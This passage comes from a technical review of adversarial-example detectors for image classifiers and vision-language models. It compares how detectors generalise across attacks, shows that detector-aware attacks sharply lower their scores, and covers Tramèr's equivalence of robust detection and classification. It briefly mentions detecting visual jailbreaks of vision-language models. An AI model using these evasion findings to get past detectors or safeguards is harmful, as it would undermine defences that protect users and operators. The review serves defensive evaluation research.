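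After training on FGSM, the detector averages 98.8% accuracy across the seven other attacks in the results grid. The reported average of 99.8% matches only the five closest variants: BIM, PGD, MI-FGSM, DI-FGSM and R-FGSM, which takes a random step before the usual one. The lowest score is 94.5%, on TIPIM, an attack designed to hide people's identities from face-recognition systems.

The next table shows part of the grid in macro-F1, a score that gives clean and attacked pictures equal weight.

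| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM | TI-FGSM | TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 94.4% | 84.4% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 97.2% | 89.1% |
| TI-FGSM | 94.6% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| TIPIM | 95.8% | 93.5% | 93.6% | 97.5% | 98.1% |

The attacks fall into two groups, and a detector trained on one group does worse on the other. TI-FGSM smooths the gradient before each step, which makes its noise smoother than FGSM's. TIPIM's noise is probably similar to TI-FGSM's, since a detector trained on TI-FGSM also detects TIPIM well. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute other detectors' low scores on TIPIM to a difference between physical and digital attacks, but they also list TIPIM among their gradient-based attacks.

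The 84.4% looks worse than it is. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, where

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For each class, TP counts the pictures correctly put in it, FP those wrongly put in it, and FN those wrongly left out. The detector could have scored 94.5% accuracy and 84.4% macro-F1 if about 7% of the test pictures were clean and nearly all its errors were missed attacks. In that case, it caught about 94% of the TIPIM pictures. If every column used the same clean pictures, its false positive rate was at most about 0.7%, because it made almost no errors in the FGSM column. The missed attacks lower macro-F1 so much because there are many of them relative to the number of clean pictures. Accuracy can instead make a detector look better than it is, since one that flagged every picture would score about 93%.

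A second grid uses a budget of 10/255, and the FGSM-trained detector's macro-F1 on TIPIM rises to 98.8%. Zhang and colleagues present this grid as a test of different noise strengths, but they don't say whether its detectors trained at 5/255 or at 10/255. Only training at 5/255 would make it a test of an unknown strength. *MEAD* gives better evidence. It trained three detectors on PGD at about 8/255, tested them on a wide range of budgets, and found that detectors generally caught strong noise more easily than weak noise.

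*NeuroTrace* tries to separate its training attacks from its test attacks more clearly. Its detector records which parts of the classifier a picture activates and how they connect, then gives the graph to a second network. In the mixed-attack experiment, that network was at least 99.75% accurate on each of its six training attacks. A stricter test trains the network on three white-box attacks and tests it on three black-box ones, then does the reverse.

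On CIFAR-10, the network trained on white-box attacks was 98.3% accurate on each black-box attack. The network trained on black-box attacks was 100% accurate on FGSM and Auto-PGD and 96.7% accurate on PGD. These percentages match a test with 30 clean and 30 attacked images, in which the first network raised one false alarm and missed no attacked images. With so few clean images, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 15%.

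White-box and black-box attacks can also leave similar-looking noise. All six attacks had an L∞ budget of up to 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels, which is nearly ten times the usual 8. The noise may therefore have been easy to detect whichever algorithm made it.

### Misplaced thresholds and the wrong features

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that does not use the target classifier. It reduces each picture to 51 numbers, of which 39 describe how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and nine describe the picture's frequencies. A small classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the picture is adversarial. The cross-attack tests cover FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures.

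Yang and colleagues tried three small classifiers. When the test attack differs from the training attack, their table gives an average accuracy of about 96.9% for a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two classes with a single boundary, and about 95.2% for XGBoost, a set of decision trees. They name XGBoost as the best overall, but it beats the SVM only in AUROC, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures (about 0.996 to 0.985). The threshold it learns from one attack works less well on others than the SVM's does.

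The lowest score in the grid, 86.2% accuracy, shows the same problem. It came from a small neural network trained on CW and tested on DAmageNet, where its AUROC was 0.992. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for A4D, an AUROC that high allows over 95% accuracy with the best threshold. The network still separated adversarial pictures from clean ones, but the threshold that suited CW was wrong for DAmageNet.

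Yang and colleagues also report 86.8% to 98.2% accuracy in detecting visual jailbreaks, pictures that cause a vision-language model to answer harmful requests. They describe this as a test on a new attack, but they divided the jailbreak pictures into training and test sets, so the detector may have been trained on the same attack it was tested on.

Moving the threshold can't help if a new attack barely changes the detector's score. The detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* sets its threshold from clean pictures but uses attacked pictures to decide what to measure. It converts the activity inside a vision-language model into 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. It selects the 256 features that respond most strongly to attacked pictures and flags any picture that activates too many of them.

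The table gives the detection rate on M-Attack, an attack designed to transfer between models. The training examples for the last two columns came from SSA-CWA, an older attack.

| Pictures | One layer, chosen with M-Attack | One layer, chosen with SSA-CWA | Three layers, chosen with SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 (photographs) | 95% | 35% | 99% |
| LLaVA (photographs) | 86% | 58% | 99% |
| Medical | 79% | 30% | 90% |

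Both attacks add noise to the picture, so a detector can fail even on a new algorithm from the same family, much as the denoiser HGD failed on BIM. The paper shows that on NIPS17 the scores of clean and attacked pictures overlapped so much that no threshold would have separated them. A simpler detector, which compares a picture's activity with the averages for clean and attacked pictures, fell from 87% to 4% on the same pictures.

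Measuring three layers of the model instead of one almost completely solves the problem. But the experiments that identified the best layers used FOA-Attack, which activates nearly the same features as M-Attack, so the choice of layers was not independent of the test attack.

A detector can also wrongly flag clean pictures of an unfamiliar kind. The single-layer detector, whose features and threshold were based on ordinary photographs, was meant to flag 2% of clean pictures, but its published scores imply that it flagged about 41 of 100 clean medical pictures. Using three layers reduced this to about 13. Detectors trained on clean pictures share this weakness, because their thresholds also depend on future clean pictures resembling the earlier ones.

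### New families of attack

Kang and colleagues built their varied attacks to test hardened classifiers. The evidence on how detectors handle new families of attacks is more scattered. Some tests that sound relevant, such as the patch test in *The Unseen Adversaries*, use attacks from only one family.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) includes a test on a different family of attack from the one used in training. The target classifier is CLIP, which labels a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. The detector compares the picture with 70 general captions about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, including how much they change when it slightly shifts or blurs the picture. A small network trained on PGD attacks then uses these numbers to classify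 the picture as adversarial or clean.

The test attacks include Flow, which warps the picture smoothly. The table gives AUROC averaged over three image sets and three versions of CLIP. The last column is for a much simpler detector that isn't trained on any attacks and uses only CLIP's confidence in its answer.

| Test attack | Trained on that attack | Trained on PGD | Confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
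| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.939 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 | 0.873 |
| CW | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.781 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.853 |

Not knowing the attack hurts detection least for AutoAttack, whose main component is a version of PGD, and most for the warp, where the score of 0.928 is still far above guessing. A detector that measures CLIP's responses can plausibly transfer between attack families, because every successful attack has to change those responses somehow.

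If the scores follow bell curves as before, training on PGD instead of Flow lowers the detection rate for warped pictures from about 98% to about 66% at a false positive rate of 5%. The assumption seems reasonable here because it predicts a detection rate of about 93% for one version of the detector with an AUROC of 0.987, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured 92.85%.

*Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* trains a detector on artificial noise to prepare it for new attacks. The method measures the mean and covariance of noise from the FGSM attack, varies both at random, and draws new noise from the resulting distributions. It keeps this noise only at scattered points along edges in the prominent parts of a picture. The detector learns to tell pictures with this noise from clean ones.

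Its AUROC was at least 0.986 on eight other attacks that add faint noise and between 0.922 and 0.988 on five that use image generators. On faces with adversarial stickers, glasses or masks, it reached 0.9999. EPSAD, a rival that uses the diffusion-based Expected Perturbation Score, reached at least 0.99 on the faint noise but only 0.151 on Diff-PGD, so it usually gave the clean picture a more suspicious score than the attacked one. Diff-PGD's more natural-looking pictures may explain the reversal.

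Success on attack families left out of training still depends on designing the method with some knowledge of them. The paper limits noise to small areas because generator-based attacks and patches concentrate their changes there. Without the step that restricts noise to edges, AUROC on Diff-PGD fell from 0.922 to 0.555.

The paper also offers a theorem to explain why training on varied FGSM noise should cover all other attacks. The theorem assumes that the other attacks' noise has a similar mean and spread, which a defender can't know about a future attack. It also assumes a limit on the size of the noise, so it has little bearing on adversarial stickers.

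### Clean-trained and attack-trained detectors compared

In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results, the PGD-trained detector beats the confidence score in 26 of the 36 combinations of test attack, image set and CLIP version. Most of its lead comes from STL-10, a set of small photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, the confidence score does better against CW with all three versions of CLIP. On CIFAR-10, both detectors have an average AUROC of 0.945 on warps.

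*MEAD* compares three detectors trained on PGD attacks with feature squeezing and MagNet, which train only on clean pictures. The three are LID; KD-BU, which estimates how rare a picture's features are and how uncertain the classifier is; and a detector based on natural scene statistics (NSS), which describe typical patterns of brightness in photographs. The test uses a different kind of attack, which rotates and shifts the picture until the classifier fails.

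The next table gives the AUROC for this attack alone and the average AUROC over four groups of attacks. One group is the rotation attack, and the other three limit the noise by its L1, L2 or L∞ norm.

| Detector | Training | CIFAR-10, rotation | CIFAR-10, average | MNIST, rotation | MNIST, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | PGD | 0.885 | 0.718 | 0.871 | 0.907 |
| LID | PGD | 0.880 | 0.640 | 0.981 | 0.854 |
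| KD-BU | PGD | 0.654 | 0.530 | 0.760 | 0.515 |
| Feature squeezing | Clean | 0.627 | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.728 |
| MagNet | Clean | 0.799 | 0.646 | 0.869 | 0.934 |

NSS and LID beat both clean-trained detectors on rotations, even though clean training should help most against a new family of attacks. What a detector measures matters more here than whether it has trained on an attack. Feature squeezing rounds colours or smooths pixels, which doesn't undo a rotation, so it is unlikely to detect one. NSS and LID may be responding to how unusual the rotated pictures look, since the attack could turn a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 30 degrees. If so, they would probably also flag a harmless photograph from a tilted camera.

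Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, tested the same two clean-trained detectors on more families of attacks. Feature squeezing was 67.8% accurate on patches and 74.4% on rotations and shifts, while MagNet was 57.3% and 54.9% accurate. Both were about 50% accurate on blurred pictures and those with a few changed pixels, which is no better than guessing if half the pictures were clean.

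The result for changed pixels is surprising, because Xu and colleagues found that feature squeezing caught over 80% of such attacks on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that many of the altered pictures in the newer test hadn't fooled the classifier. Feature squeezing rarely flags failed attacks, so the test would have counted them as misses. Most of the patches probably did fool the classifier, in which case this doesn't explain the poor result on patches.

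### Several attacks at once

The averages in the *MEAD* table are low partly because of a strict scoring rule. An attacker can prepare several versions of the same picture with different attacks and needs only one of them to get through. *MEAD* therefore counts a picture as detected only if

$$\min_{a} s(x_a) > \tau$$

where x_a is the version made with attack a, s is the detector's score, τ is the threshold, and the minimum covers every version that fools the classifier. If a detector caught each of five attacks 90% of the time and its misses were independent, it would pass this test for only 59% of pictures. Real misses tend to coincide, so the drop is usually smaller.

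*MEAD* also varies what each attack tries to achieve. PGD normally raises the classifier's loss, which makes it confident in a wrong answer. One alternative maximises

$$1 - \sqrt{\sum_y q_y^2}$$

where q_y is the probability that the classifier gives to class y. This value is highest when the classifier is equally unsure about every class, so the attack pushes the picture towards the boundary between classes.

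Against PGD with limited L1 noise on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing had an AUROC of 0.928 when the attack used the usual loss and 0.735 when it used the alternative. LID did better against the alternative loss, with an AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.696 for the usual one. PGD is therefore not a single known attack, because changing its loss can make it much harder to detect even with the same algorithm and noise budget.

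When feature squeezing had to catch versions made with all four goals in the test, its AUROC for L1 noise was 0.754. To catch 95% of the attacked pictures, it would have had to flag 65% of clean ones, compared with 25% when the attacks used only the usual loss. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) points out that this kind of attacker needs much less information than one who designs an attack around the detector. The attacker only has to try more than one attack and doesn't need to know that a detector exists.

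### An attack that takes the detector into account

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested attacks optimised against both CLIP and the detector. The table compares CIFAR-10 results for these attacks and ordinary ones. In both cases, the detector had trained on the type of attack it faced or a close equivalent.

| Attack | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 |
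| CW | 0.996 | 0.786 |
| Flow | 0.999 | 0.769 |

This lowers the detector's performance much more than an unfamiliar algorithm did. By the same bell-curve estimate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.769 catches only about 27% of the warped pictures at a false positive rate of 5%. On STL-10, the detector-aware scores were a little higher, between 0.814 and 0.860.

The detector still outperformed four rivals that measure distances between CLIP's features. The rivals' averages ranged from 0.648 to 0.752 across the two image sets. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give few details of how the attack balanced its two goals, so it is hard to tell how much further a more determined attacker could lower these scores.

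## Attackers who know the detector: tests and a proof

The response-profile detector did much worse once the attack targeted the detector as well as the classifier. Tests with fixed attacks can't reveal this kind of weakness. A fixed attack makes one altered copy of each picture, and the detector may catch every copy. An attacker with a noise budget of ε can instead choose any picture within that distance of the original. The detector protects a clean picture x, with correct label y, only if

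$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y \text{ and the detector accepts } x+\delta\big] = 0$$

where f gives the classifier's label, and the bracket is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A fixed attack checks a single δ. If the detector catches that one, the maximum could still be 1.

Tramèr (2021) surveyed 14 published detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* and found that most of their builders had tried only fixed attacks before concluding that the detector was robust in general. Many earlier detectors failed when researchers later tested them with attacks adapted to the detector.

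### How a fixed attack can favour the wrong detector

*USAD* (June 2026) contains a clear example. Its detector judges a batch of pictures at once, using two measures based on the classifier's inner features. One is the spread of the batch,

$$V = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[k(h(x), h(x'))\big]$$

where h(x) stands for the features of a picture and k is the similarity, between 0 and 1, of two different pictures in the batch. The detector compares this spread with that of a reference set of clean pictures. For the other measure, it adds slight random noise to each picture several times and records how the features vary.

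To set the threshold, the detector mixes the batch with the reference pictures, splits them randomly into two new groups and repeats the comparison. It does this many times. If the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the original split is equivalent to another random split, so its result ranks in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This proves a limit on the false alarm rate, but how well the detector catches attacks still has to be tested.

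The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 batches that the detector flagged when every image in the batch was adversarial, with a noise budget of 4/255. Each detector-aware attack is designed to fool the classifier while evading the measure in its row.

| Measure | Attack | 10 pictures | 20 pictures | 30 pictures | 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
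| Spread | Detector-aware | 18.6% | 32.6% | 41.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | Ordinary PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Response to noise | Detector-aware | 38.8% | 71.4% | 76.8% | 91.4% |
| Both | Ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both | Detector-aware | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Testing against a fixed attack can rank two detectors in the wrong order, as well as overstate how good they are. Against ordinary PGD, the response to noise seems to add nothing to the spread, so a defender would keep only the spread. But against an attacker who knows the detector, the spread is much weaker than the response to noise.

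The combined detector's strong result comes from batches in which every picture was adversarial. When 10 of the 50 pictures in a batch were adversarial, the detector flagged only 35% of batches, even with ordinary PGD.

### Whether changing weights make evasion hard

Sutanto and Lee argue at the end of *Real-Time Adversarial Attack Detection with Deep Image Prior* that an attacker who knows their detector would find it difficult to prepare a picture that gets past it. The detector adjusts the weights of its deep image prior to every incoming picture, so the attacker doesn't face one fixed network. Sutanto and Lee didn't test this argument.

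The weights do change, but predictably. The fit always starts from the trained weights of the blurring network, θ_B, and takes K steps:

$$\theta_0 = \theta_B, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - u(x, \theta_0, \ldots, \theta_k), \qquad \hat x = g_{\theta_K}(x)$$

where u is the step that Adam chooses. None of this is random, and none of it is secret from an attacker who has the detector. Apart from rounding errors, the same picture always leads to the same weights, the same copy and the same score. The whole procedure is therefore a fixed function of the picture, like an ordinary network.

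The fit makes the detector a more complicated function of the picture, which may slow an attacker down. To follow gradients, the attacker has to calculate how the result of the fit depends on the picture. For the detector's two or ten steps, this is long but feasible, and MAML's training uses the same kind of calculation. The weights also hardly change in so few steps.

If a defence's gradients are hard to optimise through, an attack may fail for that reason alone, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Learning to Verify* gives this as one reason to report how often an attack succeeds.

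An ordinary deep image prior is arguably less predictable, because it starts from random weights and a random input. Two fits to the same picture give slightly different copies. Tramèr says it is an open question whether this kind of randomness makes a defence more robust, and adds that such defences are notoriously hard to evaluate.

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019) found in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* that adversarial changes can also be smooth and natural-looking. Changing the weights for each picture does not by itself keep such changes out of the copy.

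### Informed attacks on deep-image-prior defences

Ding and colleagues came closest to testing Sutanto and Lee's argument when they attacked their own label-change method for removing noise. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and the defence and runs PGD against both together. Parts of the defence have no usable gradient, so the attack relies on a standard approximation. They ran the tests on CIFAR-10 with noise limits of 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels.

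At a budget of 2, the label-change method stayed accurate and was about 3 points ahead of DIPDefend, while the three defences built on trained networks lost much of their accuracy. At budgets of 4 and 8, the label-change method led DIPDefend by about 10 points and the super-resolution defence by up to 50.

They also tried HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the labels the defended classifier returns, not gradients. They allowed it 200, 1,000 or 2,500 queries per picture, and the label-change method again did best of the five. They describe the method as robust for an "acceptable query budget", meaning up to about 1,000 queries.

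The two defences that refit a network to every picture did better than the fixed networks when the attacker could attack the whole system. This gives some support to Sutanto and Lee, though Ding and colleagues suggest that the rival defences did worse because nobody had designed them with such attacks in mind.

The attack may also have been too weak for the results to be conclusive. Ding and colleagues highlight accuracies against 15 steps of PGD, while other recent tests use 80 or 100. A thorough attack on a deep image prior takes a lot of computation because every query to this defence requires a fit of 1,000 steps, so 2,500 queries take 2.5 million steps for one picture. The computation required is an obstacle for some attackers, but it also discourages researchers from running the test that would expose a weakness. The attack also used an approximate gradient, so it is unclear how well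 an attack with a more accurate one would do.

Evading a detector that compares a picture with its cleaned copy should be at least as hard as defeating noise removal that uses the same copy. An attack on noise removal succeeds if the copy gets a wrong label. To evade the detector, an attacker needs the classifier to label the picture wrongly and respond almost identically to the copy, so the copy will normally get the wrong label too. The blurring-network detector still needs its own test, because Sutanto and Lee make the copy in two or ten steps from known weights, while Ding and colleagues use a full fit from a random start.

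### Recent detectors that judge one picture at a time

Two detectors from late 2026 come with results against attackers who know the detector, and both were trained on attacked images. In October, *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) examined what happens when a defender replaces the classifier. A detector that reads the old classifier's inner layers doesn't work on the new one. Without adaptation, its detector had an average AUROC of 0.299, well below chance. GraphRectify keeps the part that relates the layers and retrains only the part that translates the new classifier's features.

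The test used three image sets and a noise budget of 8/255. Each attack gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. The detector's average AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. The attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%.

If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.877 means the detector catches about half of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. The detector's accuracy was 70.8% at the threshold Vashagh and Razavi-Far fixed in advance.

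The detector did better against longer attacks, even though a longer search should find pictures that are at least as hard to detect. Its AUROC was 0.836 against FGSM, which takes a single step, 0.874 against 20 steps of PGD, and 0.912 against 100 steps of an attack modelled on Auto-PGD. The longer attacks probably used their extra steps to make the classifier more confident in the wrong label, which doesn't help the attacker once the label has changed. If so, 0.877 overstates the detector's performance. Vashagh and Razavi-Far themselves call for stronger detector-aware attacks and for other kinds of noise.

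In November, *Learning to Verify* described signature-guided training. The defender copies the classifier and trains the copy, called the verifier, on pictures made to fool both networks at once. For an incoming picture x that the classifier labels ŷ, the suspicion score is

$$A(x) = 1 - \pi(\hat y \mid x)$$

where π(ŷ | x) is the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. Each class has its own threshold, set so that the detector rejects about 5% of clean pictures. The "signatures" are typical patterns of activity inside the classifier for each class. During training, they help to produce pictures that resemble the wrong class internally as well.

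The table shows the share of successful attacks that the detector accepted. Attacks in the first three attack columns have a budget of 8/255, and the CW-style attack has a Euclidean (L2) budget of 3.0. The last column covers four simpler scores, such as the classifier's confidence, each tested against an attack designed for it with a budget of 8/255.

| Pictures | PGD | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack, refined | CW-style, L2 | Simpler scores |
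|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 57.5% | 57.1% | 95.6% | 98.0–100% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 94.5% | 97.0–98.6% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.7–100% |

The verifier does much better than the simpler scores, but it still misses more than half of the attacks at 8/255. The nearly equal results for the first three attacks are weak evidence about how it would handle unknown algorithms, because all three are gradient searches against the same detector within the same limit.

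Differences in noise strength probably explain much of the pattern in the L2 results, which might otherwise look like a failure to cope with a new kind of noise. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN picture has 3,072 values, so noise that changes every value by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of only 1.74. An L2 budget of 3.0 allows noise almost twice as long. A full-size STL-10 picture, 96 pixels square, has 27,648 values, so the same change to every value has a length of 5.2. The L2 budget is therefore the smaller one on STL-10, where the detector did better on L2 noise.

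The verifier works because it is trained on detector-aware attacks. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, this training reduced the share of attacks that the detector accepted from 99.8% to 53.8%. The signatures made detection slightly worse, but they helped the verifier label clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

This is discouraging for clean-trained detectors, which don't get such training. Two of the simpler scores, the classifier's confidence and a related measure called energy, need no attacked pictures, and informed attackers got past them at least 97% of the time. On CIFAR-10 their AUROCs were below 0.03, meaning that attacked pictures nearly always scored as cleaner than clean ones. Neither score involves reconstructing the picture, so these results aren't direct evidence about the blurring-network detector, but they show that a detector can do well on ordinary attacks and still fail against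 informed attackers.

### Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier

However many attacks a detector survives, the next one may succeed. Tramèr shows that if a detector were robust, anyone could use it to build a robust classifier.

Suppose a detector D either labels each picture or rejects it. D is robust on a clean picture x at distance ε if it gives x the correct label y and, for every picture within ε of x, either labels it y or rejects it. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, because otherwise a detector could be perfectly robust by rejecting everything.

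The new classifier receives a picture x̂, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from x. It works as follows:

1. If D accepts x̂, output D's label.
2. If D rejects x̂, search all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for any picture x′ that D accepts, and output D's label for x′.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

When D is robust on x, the classifier never has to guess, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and D accepts it. The search may come across a different picture first, but that doesn't matter. For any x′ it finds, the triangle inequality gives

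$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

Every picture within ε of x gets either the label y or a rejection. D accepted x′, so its label must be y. If D accepts x̂ straight away, the label is right for the same reason.

For example, suppose ε is 8 brightness levels and the attacker moves a single pixel from 100 to 104. The search covers values from 100 to 108. These are all within 8 of the original value, so whatever the search finds, D can't have accepted it with a wrong label.

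If D is robust on 90% of clean pictures at distance ε, the new classifier is therefore robust on at least 90% at ε/2. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a message can only be 000 or 111, the receiver can notice up to two wrong digits but can correct only one.

Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any picture if the classifier gives a different label to some other picture within ε/2 of it. Suppose this detector accepted an attacked picture, at distance up to ε from x, with a wrong label. Then everything within ε/2 of the attacked picture would have that wrong label, including a point halfway to x. But that point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the detector can't have accepted the attacked picture. The detector also rejects every clean picture on which the classifier isn't robust.

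Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two in distance and the cost of the search.

### What the published claims would imply

If a CIFAR-10 detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, then by the theorem it yields a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote in 2021, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that budget. Claiming such a detector would therefore have implied an advance of about 11 points in robust classification, where progress has been slow. The record may be higher now, so applying this check to a new detector requires the current figure.

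Most papers don't report robust accuracy for the classifier and detector together. Tramèr estimates it from

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{classifier error})$$

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the share of attacked pictures that the detector misses. This treats the published attacks as if they were the worst possible ones, as a general claim of robustness would require.

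For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results imply a more robust classifier than the best one known. Feature squeezing's ImageNet results, for example, imply at least 67% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5, where the best classifier had 54%. Another detector, by Raghuram and others, implies at least 74% on MNIST at a distance where the best classifier had 0%. The test allowed more noise than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another.

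The same check is useful for the blurring network, which had 88.3% accuracy against BIM on ImageNet, apparently at a budget of 10 levels. If half of those pictures were clean, its two error rates add up to 23.4%. Combined with a classifier that mislabels about 22% of clean photographs, as ResNet-152 does, this implies a robust accuracy of about 55% at 5/255. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 30%.

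This casts doubt on Sutanto and Lee's broader statement that the detector works regardless of the type of attack, not on the BIM result itself. If the detector caught every attack within 10 levels, they would also have made a remarkable discovery about classifiers. It's much more likely that some attack within that limit gets past the detector.

The figures in *Learning to Verify* pass the check easily. On CIFAR-10, they imply only about 30% at 4/255. Once the attacker knows the detector, the reported performance drops to a plausible level.

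Tramèr found further support in defences that come with a mathematical guarantee for each picture. The best certified classifier for CIFAR-10 at the time was provably right on 39% of pictures at 4/255. The best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, close to what the factor of two predicts. Both proven rates are far below the success rates reported for detectors on fixed attacks.

### Where the theorem stops

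The search in the second step is usually impossible to carry out. At 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine levels, which gives as many as 9³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with more than 2,900 digits. No known shortcut always works when the detector is a deep network. So a robust detector could exist even if no one can build an equally robust classifier that runs in a reasonable time.

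Whether the theorem makes a strong claim implausible thus depends on whether huge amounts of computation would help a classifier. Tramèr suspects they wouldn't. Classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data, since hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their training pictures but fail on new ones. The construction needs no more training pictures than the detector did, and it uses its extra computation only after training. This argument rests on experience, though, and Tramèr says the answer isn't known.

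The theorem also does not apply to detectors meant only to catch existing attacks. Such a detector can work perfectly on PGD and CW while accepting other adversarial images within the same distance, so its existence does not imply a robust classifier. It may still be useful to a defender who mostly expects people to run published attack software.

The theorem doesn't cover stickers because its proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't obey it. For example, adding a small patch in one corner of a picture and then another in the opposite corner takes two small steps, but no single small patch turns the first picture into the last. Counting changed pixels wherever they are does give a proper distance, so the theorem covers attacks on a few scattered pixels. It doesn't cover batch detectors such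 as USAD's, which don't classify single pictures.

### Defences that compute after the picture arrives

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) began a theoretical comparison of detection with mitigation, which means answering correctly despite the attack. In the current version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a defence can succeed either way. It publishes a model and a rule for flagging inputs, and keeps a string of random bits private. The attacker studies the model and sends a batch of inputs. The defence wins if its answers are mostly right, or if it flags the batch noticeably more or less often than a natural one.

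The attacker has no noise budget here and may send any input that passes for natural. There need not be a clean original within a known distance, so Tramèr's search would have no defined region to cover. Both sides are limited by computation instead.

For classification, Gluch and colleagues prove that every task a program of limited size can learn has either a single attack that defeats every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, or a single defence that withstands every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's, or both. Ignoring constants, this means that at least one side, given a trillion operations, is certain to beat every opponent with well under a million. The theorem doesn't establish which side that is for photographs, and it doesn't cover the more usual case in which the two sides have similar resources.

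They also construct classification tasks in which, if public-key encryption is secure, a defender within the limit can neither classify the attacker's inputs correctly nor tell them from natural ones. So no detection method can work for every classification task, even if it seems sensible for images.

Another of their results is relevant to the deep image prior. They compare a defence that publishes a fixed model with one that does extra computation after it has seen the input. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they construct tasks where the second kind succeeds and every defence of the first kind with the same training budget fails. This gives some theoretical support to the idea behind Sutanto and Lee's argument and counts against the suspicion that computation after training can't provide robustness.

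This support is limited because these are artificial generative tasks, where each input has many valid answers, and labelling a photograph isn't that kind of task. The advantage also disappears if the extra computation is small enough to include in the published model, because the attacker can then study it along with the rest of the model. An ordinary deep image prior takes thousands of steps, which might be too many to include, but the blurring network takes only two per photograph, which is probably few enough.
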